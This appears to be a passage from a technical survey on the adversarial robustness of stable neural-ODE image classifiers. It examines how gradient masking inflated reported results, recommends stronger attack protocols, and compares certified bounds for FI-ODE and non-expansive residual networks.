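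The Square Attack should have caught this, but it was too weak at this budget. It left the CIFAR-100 network without an ODE layer at 84.52% accuracy, while the full ensemble reduced the same network to 0.00%. The evidence for SODEF's 79.10% accuracy therefore came almost entirely from gradient attacks.

The sweep also casts doubt on SODEF's best-known result, 55.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an l∞ budget of 0.1. That network used T = 5, and at T = 5 AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 3.34% with an l2 budget of 0.5, which is effectively smaller. To first order, an l∞ attack changes the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and an l2 attack by ε times the gradient's length. For 3,072 normally distributed entries, the sum is about 44 times the length. Even if 0.1 refers to normalised pixels, which makes it about 0.02 on the usual scale, the l∞ budget allows nearly twice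 the change in the loss. SODEF most likely appeared far more robust under the larger budget because the PGD attack was worse at finding adversarial examples.

### SODEF's transfer study

Kang and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 SODEF network with images made on a ResNet-18 without an ODE layer. These images reduced accuracy to 34% with PGD and 59% with FGSM, compared with 55.59% and 68.05% when the attacks used SODEF's own gradients. A transferred attack that lowers accuracy more than a direct one is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

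Kang and colleagues named gradient masking as a possible reason. They replied that SODEF under transfer attack was still more accurate than other neural ODEs under direct attack, which kept 3% to 4% accuracy. The direct attack evidently worked on those networks, while SODEF's 34% was measured with attacks transferred from a surrogate that may share only some of SODEF's weaknesses. The 34% is another upper bound on SODEF's robust accuracy, and the true figure could be much lower.

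An appendix seems to contradict this study. In it, PGD run directly on SODEF reduced accuracy to 29.2%, while images transferred from two networks without ODE layers reduced it to 43.9% and 51.3%. Kang and colleagues concluded that the ODE block does not mask gradients. But they tested the small SODEF with a linear layer, in which all classes share one equilibrium point. The result is weak evidence about a nonlinear layer with several attractors, for which the transfer attack had been stronger.

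### The re-evaluation by Croce and colleagues

Croce and colleagues re-tested SODEF in 2022 as one of nine defences that run an iterative computation at test time. They used the original code and weights, with T = 5, on features from the adversarially trained TRADES network.

For each of 1,000 test images, Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the TRADES network alone for 100 iterations, separately with cross-entropy, the CW margin and the targeted DLR loss for three wrong classes. They then gave the resulting images to SODEF and counted the attack as successful if any version of a test image fooled it. The last row of the table shows a second SODEF model, built on a larger adversarially trained network, for which they used nine target classes. All figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

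| Extractor and budget | Without SODEF | SODEF, original claim | SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, l∞ 8/255 | 53.9 | 57.76 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| TRADES, l2 0.5 | 59.1 | 67.75 | 66.8 | 58.2 |
| Larger network, l∞ 8/255 | 66.56 | 71.28 | – | 65.02 |

With SODEF, accuracy was slightly lower than without it in every row, and the layer doubled the computation at test time.

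The two transfer columns differ by almost 9 points because of how AutoAttack returns its results. If it finds no adversarial example for an image, or if the network already misclassifies the image, it returns the original. TRADES withstands AutoAttack on about 54% of the images, so SODEF receives these unperturbed and classifies nearly all of them correctly. This transfer test could therefore hardly have given SODEF less than 54%, however fragile it was. AutoAttack also stops perturbing an image once TRADES misclassifies it. An image that has barely crossed TRADES's decision boundary may still lie on the correct side of SODEF's, which accounts for the other 7 points. APGD kept raising the loss within the same perturbation budget, and the resulting images fooled SODEF as well.

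Kang and colleagues had attacked SODEF both directly and with this kind of transfer. Neither attack was reliable, because the direct one had to pass through the ODE layer and the transferred one consisted mostly of clean images.

With 1,000 images, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The claimed 57.76% is 3.5 standard errors above the measured 52.2%, and the sample was not unusually hard, since TRADES alone scored 53.9% on it and 53.69% in the original paper. The claimed gain is therefore very unlikely to be real. The evidence that SODEF makes TRADES worse is weaker. The 1.7-point deficit is 17 images, and its standard error depends on how many images only one of the two networks classified correctly, which Croce and colleagues do not report. If there were 100 such images, the deficit would be less than two standard errors. The attacks on the two networks also differed.

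The larger model gives stronger evidence of a loss. Its accuracy fell to 64.20% when images also had to be classified correctly under AutoAttack run directly on SODEF, compared with 66.56% for the network without the layer. The two-decimal percentages suggest the full test set of 10,000 images, in which case the difference is 236 images, too many to attribute to chance.

These results are consistent with the two-attractor example. SODEF and the original classifier share a frozen feature extractor, and perturbations that move the features across the original classifier's decision boundary also move them across SODEF's. The ODE layer's boundary is apparently close to the original linear layer's.

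Croce and colleagues did not re-test the naturally trained SODEF models, including those with 79.10% on CIFAR-100 and 82.81% on CIFAR-10. They chose the TRADES version because its weights were available. Their result shows that the layer added nothing to features that were already robust, but not what it does for ordinary features. The CIFAR-10 network with T = 5 has the same design as the one with T = 10, and AutoAttack breaks it on almost every image. Adversarial images optimized to a high loss on the T = 5 network could be tried on the T = 10 network with little compute.

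### Masked gradients without an ODE

A defence by Alfarra and colleagues, also among the nine, has the same weakness as a strong attractor. It adjusts each image at test time to raise the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. This flattens the loss around the image, which hampers gradient attacks and attacks that compare scores, but it doesn't move the decision boundary. The original paper reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence with RayS, which needs only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without it.

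Gradients can also mislead an attacker when nothing about the network suggests they will. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-denoising network in front of a frozen classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and adds a learned correction to its input, much as an Euler step does. They trained only the denoiser, using adversarial training with a learning rate of about one millionth for at most one pass through the data. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few points, while an adaptive attack based on BPDA fooled the classifier on nearly every image.

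The Square Attack was partly effective against these networks, but it failed against an ensemble that picked one of three networks at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, with adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, this ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under the adaptive attack. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it warns the user and suggests its version for randomized defenses, which contains only gradient attacks and can therefore fail when the gradients are misleading.

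Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical anomalies and found none. Their front end has neither an adaptive solver nor a designed attractor, so the cause must be different from the one proposed for SODEF. The case still matters for neural ODEs because it shows that an attack can't be trusted just because the whole network is differentiable, which is a common argument. ASODE has a similar layout, with its ODE layer in front of the classifier, and its main results rely on FGSM and PGD.

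### A sound test of a stable classifier

The most important comparison is with the same backbone without the ODE layer, attacked at least as hard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by AutoAttack accuracy and also records the lowest accuracy any known attack has reached, contains a recent example. MeanSparse, an operator that sparsifies the features of a trained network, appeared to raise the accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack, APGD with BPDA, reduced it to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 42.25%. As with SODEF, the apparent benefit of a module added after training disappeared under a stronger attack.

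The attacker should next try transferring adversarial images from the backbone. This means maximising the backbone's loss on every image and testing all the results on the full classifier, including those the backbone still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues also recommend other surrogates, such as the models from RobustBench. For a stable ODE layer, the best surrogates are probably networks of the same design trained with another random seed or a shorter T, since they are most likely to share its weaknesses.

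The direct attack should compute its gradients through many small fixed steps and then test the resulting images on the model with its original solver. This removes errors caused by image-dependent step sizes but not the flattening, because the exact flow is flat. To avoid the flattening, the attacker can take the gradient at a shorter T or replace the layer's Jacobian with the identity matrix, a form of BPDA that Croce and colleagues suggest for long iterative computations. Both methods give the right direction in the two-attractor equation. When sweeping over T, the evaluator should then report the worst case over the images found at all values of T. If accuracy still rises with T, the flow may be responsible.

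APGD with cross-entropy, the CW margin and the targeted DLR loss, each run from several random starts, covers saturation of the softmax. Square and RayS use no gradients, so they cover cases in which every gradient is useless. RayS is particularly important for attractors because it needs only the predicted label, which still changes at the boundary when the score is too flat to guide Square. An image should count as robust only if it survives all of these attacks.

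Finally, the attack budget should grow until the classifier fails. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. A higher measured accuracy proves that the attack is failing. Accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives figures for comparison. Under AutoAttack, small residual networks trained with ten-step PGD kept 46.95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

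### How the newer designs compare

None of the stable image classifiers from 2022 to 2026 described so far comes with all of these tests.

| Design | Attacks in its own paper | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| LyaNet, 2022 | Ten-step PGD | Transfer and gradient-free attacks |
| ASODE, 2022 | Mainly FGSM and PGD | Transfer and gradient-free attacks, varied T |
| Shifted weight matrix, 2024 | FGSM | All iterative attacks |
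| Minimal weight change, 2025 | FGSM and its l2 version | All iterative attacks |
| Contractivity penalty, 2025 | FGSM, PGD, transfer from plain networks | Gradient-free attacks, usual budgets |
| Zubov-Net, 2025 | Five gradient attacks, transfer, Square, AutoAttack | AutoAttack on the plain backbone, fixed-step gradients |

The contractive Hamiltonian networks of 2022 were tested only against random noise, and the exponent penalty that Kuehn and Wöhrer published in 2026 was tested only on a two-dimensional toy problem. AROS, which detects unfamiliar images, has not yet been tested against transfer attacks.

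Luo and colleagues' evaluation of Zubov-Net comes closest to an adequate adaptive attack. They attacked the Lyapunov classifier itself, with full knowledge of the pipeline, and added attacks that do not depend on its gradients. However, their main table fails a simple check, because an iterative attack should do at least as much damage as a single-step one. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method, essentially PGD without a random start, left 75.01% accuracy, while the single-step FGSM left 56.83%. The plain ResNet-18 shows the same problem, at 61.35% and 39.66% respectively. In their stronger tests, at 16/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Zubov-Net and LyaNet to below 7%, and that of Proj-NODE, a design that forces all solutions towards a single equilibrium, to 3.31%.

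Under the same attack, Zubov-Net combined with TRADES was only 0.68 points ahead of the best adversarially trained network without Zubov-Net. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports a spread of 0.27 points for its adversarially trained networks at this budget. Confirming a gain of 0.68 points therefore takes several training runs, but Luo and colleagues report only one figure for each network.

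Adversarial training has meanwhile improved greatly. In April 2026, the best entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks this model first. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024), which measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. The model is a very large wide ResNet, and its training used 300 million synthetic images.

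The 2019 TRADES network is thus no longer the strongest baseline, although it remains a fair comparison for small models. The best adversarially trained model loses one or two points of clean accuracy, down from the ten-point loss that the stable designs were meant to avoid. A naturally trained stable network could still have the advantage of needing less compute to train, if it remains robust under attacks of this strength.

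## Certified bounds from stability and contraction

The robust accuracies reported so far are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the classifier's label for a given image, and certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. The proof uses bounds computed from the weights rather than a search for adversarial examples, so misleading gradients cannot inflate certified accuracy, but loose bounds make it too low.

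### The certified radius

A certificate compares how far a perturbation can move the logits with the margin between the top two classes. Suppose that the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant K, that the logarithmic norm of the flow never exceeds μ, and that the readout computes the logits s = Wz(T), with one row w_j of W for each class j. Changing the image by a length r moves z(T) by at most K·exp(μT)·r. This changes the difference s_y − s_j by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times that amount. The predicted class y is therefore safe against every l2 perturbation shorter than

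r = min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / (‖w_y − w_j‖·exp(μT)·K).

If the weights change over time, the integral of μ(t) replaces μT, and Guglielmi and colleagues compute this worst-case factor numerically. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the certified radius, the margin divided by 2L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) uses √2·L instead, which is also valid and gives a radius 41% larger.

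For example, if the margin is 0.6, K = 1, T = 1 and the rows of W are perpendicular unit vectors, then ‖w_y − w_j‖ = 1.41. The radius is 0.70 with μ = −0.5 and 0.16 with μ = 1. An extractor with K = 10 would make both radii ten times smaller.

Stronger contraction does not necessarily give a larger radius. If it only shrinks all distances by the same factor, the margin shrinks in proportion to the perturbation and the radius stays the same.

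The formula can also greatly underestimate the true radius. In the two-attractor equation dz/dt = z − z³, the largest slope of the right-hand side is 1, so the factor is exp(T). If z starts at 0.8 and the classifier reads the sign of z(T), the certified radius is 0.35 at T = 1 and 0.0067 at T = 5. The true radius is 0.8 at every T, so longer integration weakens both the certificate and the gradient attacks.

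The global constant causes the problem, because only states near 0 stretch differences at the rate exp(T). A bound restricted to states above 0.58, where the slope is negative, certifies a radius of 0.22 at every T. The exact radius follows because no solution crosses 0, and checking the flow at 0, the edge of the set of positive states, is enough to prove this.

### Forward invariance in FI-ODE

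A set is forward invariant if no solution that enters it ever leaves. FI-ODE, which Huang and colleagues developed from LyaNet, applies this idea to a trained classifier (the SONet paper has a different Huang as its first author). As in LyaNet, the state η starts at the same value for every image, and the image x is an input to the equation dη/dt = f(η, x).

The state η is a list of class probabilities, which are non-negative and sum to 1. With ten classes, each entry starts at 0.1. FI-ODE keeps η valid by replacing the neural network's output with the nearest vector whose entries sum to zero and whose entry i is at least −α(η_i), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A probability that has reached zero therefore cannot fall further.

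For an image of class y, the target set contains all states in which η_y is the largest entry. Huang and colleagues describe it with the function

V(η) = 1 − (η_y − max over i ≠ y of η_i),

which is 0 when class y has all the probability and 1 on the decision boundary. If V never increases at any boundary point, no solution can leave the set. The starting state is itself on the boundary, because all classes are tied there, so V has to fall strictly at that point to move the state into the set.

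The certificate must also cover attacked images. If the rate of change f has Lipschitz constant L_f with respect to the image, and V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then a perturbation of length ε changes dV/dt by at most ε·L_V·L_f. It is therefore enough to verify that, for the clean image,

dV/dt ≤ −ε·L_V·L_f at every point of the boundary.

L_V is √2, and L_f is 1 because the network consists of orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths, and ReLU activations. At ε = 0.141, V must therefore fall at a rate of at least 0.2 everywhere on the boundary. Theorem 3 of LyaNet required a similar inequality to hold along the whole attacked solution, and it used a Lipschitz constant that nobody had computed. Fixing L_f at 1 also prevents training from meeting the condition simply by scaling up f.

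Training uses LyaNet's Monte Carlo loss with this V, at 512 random states per image. The states are sampled uniformly from all probability vectors for the first 10 epochs, and the sampling shifts to the target set of the image's class over the next 50. The image classifiers train on clean images only.

Certification is a separate step because the loss covers only the sampled states. For each test image, Huang and colleagues place a grid on the decision boundary, made up of all states whose entries are multiples of 1/40 and in which class y ties with its strongest rival. They prove that every boundary point lies within 1/40 of some grid point in each coordinate. The inequality therefore holds on the whole boundary if it holds throughout a small box around each grid point. With ten classes, the grid has 41 million points.

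Huang and colleagues have two methods for checking the boxes. The faster method evaluates dV/dt at each grid point and uses Lipschitz constants to bound its change within the box. They take the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state to be 1, which appears too small because, where the constraint on entry i is active, that entry changes at rate −α(η_i), and α has a slope of about 2. The slower method uses CROWN, a verifier that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and passes the resulting bounds through the network. Huang and colleagues derived additional bounds for the projection step and used CROWN for their main results.

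On CIFAR-10, the faster method certified 0% of images with a grid spacing of 1/20, 27.40% with 1/30 and 33.46% with 1/40. CROWN certified 42.27% with 1/40 but took 240 seconds instead of 2.8. These times appear to be per image, so CROWN would take about 28 days to process the 10,000 test images on one GPU. For 100 classes, a grid with the same spacing would have more than 10³⁰ points, so the method cannot certify CIFAR-100 in this form.

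### Certified and attacked accuracy

The table gives accuracy in per cent under l2 perturbations. Huang and colleagues attacked their own models with AutoAttack. The figures for MonDEQ, a network whose output is the fixed point of a single layer, come from PGD.

| Dataset, l2 budget | Model | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | MonDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
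| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | MonDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | MonDEQ, Lipschitz bound | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Neural ODE, no Lyapunov loss | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet, Lipschitz limit | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | LyaNet, new sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
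| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

On CIFAR-10, the true robust accuracy of FI-ODE at this budget lies between 42.27% and 67.45%. The 25-point gap consists of images that a stronger attack might break or a tighter bound might certify. On MNIST, the gap widens from 3 to 17 points when the budget doubles.

LyaNet with the new sampling but no Lipschitz limit had the highest accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of 0%. It may well be the most robust model in the table, but its weights give no useful bound on its sensitivity. When Huang and colleagues added only the limit to LyaNet, its certified accuracy was 41.43%. Adding the new sampling as well raised certified accuracy by less than a point and clean accuracy by five points.

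The budgets are small. An l2 budget of 0.141 (36/255) is less than a third of the usual 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness level. FI-ODE is still the clearest evidence that a Lyapunov loss can produce real robustness without adversarial training, because its certified accuracy of 42.27% does not depend on the choice of attack.

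### Residual layers that never expand distances

The distance bounds behind contractive neural ODEs have also led to ordinary residual networks with certificates. Their basic equation is one that Guglielmi and colleagues used for comparison,

dx/dt = −Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is non-decreasing with slope at most 1. The right-hand side is minus the gradient of a convex function, so the flow never increases the distance between two points. One Euler step of size h has the Jacobian I − h·WᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. The eigenvalues of this symmetric matrix lie between 1 − h‖W‖² and 1, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The step is therefore non-expansive if h ≤ 2/‖W‖².

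Meunier and colleagues set h to this limit and obtained the Convex Potential Layer (CPL),

x → x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

A step this large approximates the flow poorly, but it keeps more of the differences between inputs. For example, if the weight matrix has a single row w, the activation is ReLU and b = 0, the layer reflects every point on one side of the plane perpendicular to w to the other side, which preserves the point's norm. The exact flow would move these points towards the plane and eventually erase their differences in the direction of w.

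Their analysis also covers skew-symmetric dynamics. Adding a term Ax with a skew-symmetric A leaves the flow non-expansive, but an Euler step of this term increases distances. The midpoint method instead gives the orthogonal matrix (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2), and solving the equation exactly gives a matrix exponential, which is also orthogonal. Certified layers already used both formulas, the first in Cayley layers and the second in skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC).

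The table compares the certified accuracies (in per cent) that Meunier and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 with that of FI-ODE. The small CPL network has 20 convolutional layers and the largest has 120. SOC+ is SOC with additional techniques that the CPL networks do not use.

| Network | Clean | l2 36/255 | l2 72/255 | l2 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL, small | 75.6 | 62.3 | 46.9 | 32.2 |
| CPL, largest | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
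| Cayley | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC, 20 layers | 78.0 | 62.7 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| SOC+, 20 layers | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| FI-ODE | 78.34 | 42.27 | – | – |

At the same perturbation size and almost the same clean accuracy, the largest CPL network has 22 points more certified accuracy than FI-ODE. Even the small CPL network is 20 points ahead, and its certificate requires only one forward pass and a division. On CIFAR-100, where the FI-ODE grid is infeasible, the largest CPL network has 47.8% clean accuracy and 33.4% certified accuracy at 36/255.

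Certified networks still lose accuracy in exchange for their guarantee. The TRADES network used in the SODEF tests kept about 59% accuracy under attack at an l2 budget of 0.5, while the best certified accuracy at the smaller budget of 0.42 (108/255) is 36.0%. The gap reflects both a real difference in robustness and the looseness of the certificate.

Results under attack indicate how loose the bound can be. On CIFAR-10, the small CPL network was more than 10 points more accurate than a 10-layer SOC network under ten-step PGD at an l2 budget of 0.8, although their certified accuracies at 36/255 differ by only 0.3 points. Meunier and colleagues suggest that CPL layers shrink some differences between inputs, which makes the network less sensitive than its bound of 1 implies, while orthogonal layers preserve lengths exactly. Ten-step PGD may also have been a weaker attack on the CPL network than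 on the SOC network.

Sherry, Celledoni and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs*, extended the construction to other solvers. No explicit Runge-Kutta method, such as Euler or RK4, is non-expansive at every step size, but many are non-expansive for this equation if h‖W‖² ≤ 2r, where r is a constant of the method (1 for Euler). When training pushes ‖W‖ above the limit, Sherry and colleagues keep the weights unchanged and divide the block into more steps. With h = 1 and ‖W‖ = 3, for instance, Euler needs five steps of 0.2. They call this approach adaptive, but the number of steps depends only on the weights and is the same for every image, so it cannot disturb gradients as DOPRI5 may have done in SONet. Their non-expansive networks were more robust on CIFAR-10 than a comparable unconstrained ResNet.

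A network made only of non-expansive layers may be unable to represent some useful functions. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) loosens the constraint by combining strongly contracting layers with layers that may expand distances. Meunier and colleagues left open which functions CPL networks can approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) answers part of this question with density results, which show that networks combining residual layers of this type with constrained linear maps can come arbitrarily close to any function in a larger class. By 2025, Ehrhardt and colleagues had also explained the layers, with code, in a book chapter for students. The accuracies in the table date from 2021 and do not indicate the current best.

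### Exact flows and computed outputs

A bound of exp(μT) applies to the exact solution of the differential equation, but the classifier uses a solver's output. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that an Euler step longer than 2 increases distances even for dz/dt = −z, whose exact solutions move closer together.

The certificate also covers the solver's output if the solver's error has a proven bound. If the computed final state is within e of the exact one for both the clean and the attacked image, the margin must be reduced by 2e·‖w_y − w_j‖. In the example with μ = −0.5, an error of 0.05 lowers the certified radius from 0.70 to 0.53. An adaptive solver's tolerance does not provide such a bound, because it limits the estimated error in each step, not the total error.

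FI-ODE's proof also concerns the exact flow. It checks the direction of f on the decision boundary without solving the equation, so the guarantee does not depend on T, but a solver with finite steps could jump across the boundary. In the FI-ODE table, the clean and attacked accuracies describe the solver's output, while the certified accuracy describes the exact flow. The solver's output should agree with the exact flow if the steps are small enough, but the proof does not give a sufficient step size.

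Non-expansive residual layers avoid this problem because the proof applies directly to the discrete network. Their certificate still depends on ‖W‖. Meunier and colleagues estimate it by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate were 1% too low in each of 120 layers, the network could in the worst case magnify distances more than 100-fold. They therefore run 100 iterations per layer before certifying, compared with one per training step.

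Rounding errors and software faults can still invalidate a certified bound. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests five leading verifiers on networks whose robustness follows from a short calculation. One type is a deep contractive network in which each block multiplies l∞ distances by at most λ < 1, so D blocks shrink a perturbation to at most λᴰ times its original size, apart from a fixed factor for the first layers. The correct logit leads the others by more than the remaining perturbation can change. The tests exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming error in widely used verifiers.
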